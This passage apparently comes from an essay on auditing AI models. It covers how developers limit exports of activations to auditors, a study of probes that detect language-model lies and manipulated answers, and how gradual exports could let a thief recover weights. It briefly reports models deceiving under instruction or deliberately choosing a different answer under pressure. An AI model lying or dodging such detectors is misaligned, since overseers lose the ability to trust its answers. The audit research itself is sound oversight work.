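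Training a copy of the model on the exports measures the harm more directly than counting vectors does, but Kesarwani and colleagues worked out the method only for decision trees. To use it on a chatbot, a developer would have to train a copy on everything exported so far, which would be expensive. A poor copy might also mean only that the developer had trained it badly.

Whatever the tally measures, it shouldn't restart when the auditor changes or when the developer fine-tunes the model, since fine-tuning usually preserves most of what the weights encode. The custodian also needs a separate record of which users contributed to each average. Otherwise, a new checker might approve the average over 31 users without knowing that the average over 35 had already been exported.

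### What a refusal costs

Using activations inside the developer's environment is different from exporting them. The best evidence on what auditors lose without activations comes from Goyal and colleagues, who varied model access, data and computing power on three audit tasks. They measured computing power by the size of the auditor's probe and ran every combination 64 times. In the table, AUC measures how well the probe separates lies or manipulated answers from honest ones.

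| Task | Models | What more access added | What more data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Reduced the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helped up to about 100 queries per model |
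| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | The first hidden layer added 0.13 to the AUC, later ones 0.01 or less | 100 to 3,000 transcripts added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

They counted levels of access from the output inward, so the first hidden layer the auditor received in the lie-detection task was the one closest to the output, which most people would call the last. In the manipulation task, the layer closest to the input also helped, adding 0.05 to the AUC.

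For lie detection, probes without activations from the model's hidden layers reached an average AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts. Probes with activations from one hidden layer reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Refusing to let the auditor use any activations would therefore weaken lie detection, and on average more transcripts wouldn't fully make up for the loss.

But if the auditor can train and test her detector on the developer's machines, refusing to export the 16 gigabytes of activations doesn't make her probes less accurate. The custodian may also be able to limit her to one layer near the output, although one of the four models, Mistral, continued to benefit from deeper layers.

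Refusing the export also prevents other researchers from looking for errors in the auditor's activations or trying a better method on them. If the custodian agrees to run their analyses on the stored file, they have to trust it to do so honestly. Once the auditor leaves, she has to go back to answer a new question.

The detector itself may be less useful to outsiders than it appears, because it works much less well on new types of lies. With full access and the most data, probes had an average AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new types. On one type, where a model deliberately chose a different answer under pressure from a harmful request, the probes for two models did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts generally made performance on new types slightly worse. An auditor would therefore gain more from permission to retrain her detector on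 other kinds of lies inside the audit environment than from exporting one version.

Goyal and colleagues caution that three tasks can't represent all audits. The lie-detection probes were trained on lies that models told when instructed to deceive, which may be easier to detect than lies in real use. The study does suggest that a developer and an auditor can bargain. A developer that refuses an export could offer more queries, more computing power or a longer stay instead.

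### Where the comparison with statistics fails

The statistical rules protect users reasonably well because each user is one of many. A model's weights are a single secret, so under these rules every export has one contributor with a 100% share. A checker who applied the rules strictly would have to block even the statement that the detector was right 94% of the time. Rules that block every export can't help a checker choose between exports, so the test for weights has to be how much information about them an export reveals.

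Ritchie also observes that disclosure often comes from poor statistics, so a researcher who follows good practice usually produces safer results. For example, a table with larger groups is both more reliable and less likely to expose anyone. In an audit, reliability and safety can conflict, because exporting more vectors from more layers gives the auditor better evidence about the model but also gives a thief more equations to solve for its weights.

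Weights also leak gradually. Ritchie recommends that checkers assume an output is harmless, then look for a plausible chain of events that would lead to a breach. For the table with a cell of 4, the checker can ask who might recognise the users and what else they would need to know. But this method doesn't work for eleven batches of 800 vectors, because the first ten don't complete the matrix and the eleventh, which does, looks the same as the others. By then the earlier batches can't be recalled, so the custodian needs to set a limit before the first export.

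Because leakage is gradual, the developer could also use it as an excuse. Without an agreed limit, it could claim that any export it dislikes is the one that reveals too much. Publishing the limit would prevent this, but the developer should choose a round number. If it announced a limit of 819 vectors and said this was a tenth of the model's width, anyone could work out the width.

Most of the numbers in the worked request have little or no testing behind them:

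| Step | Number used | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Users per table cell | 10 | A convention with long use in practice |
| Degrees of freedom for a probe | 10 | Borrowed from ordinary regressions |
| Users per average activation | 10 | Borrowed from tables, with no test of text recovery |
| Users per feature, and the dominance limit | 10 users, *p* = 10 | Borrowed from tables |
| Vectors from one layer | A tenth of the width | Algebra gives the full width for pairs from one matrix, but the tenth is a guess |
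| Numbers per shortened activation | 256 | Tested for lie detection, not for protection |
| Simulated attacks on a probe | No pass mark | Specialists haven't agreed on one |

The developer could test several of these numbers itself, because it has the model, the conversations and every earlier export. For instance, it could try to recover text from averages over different numbers of users while the auditor watches.
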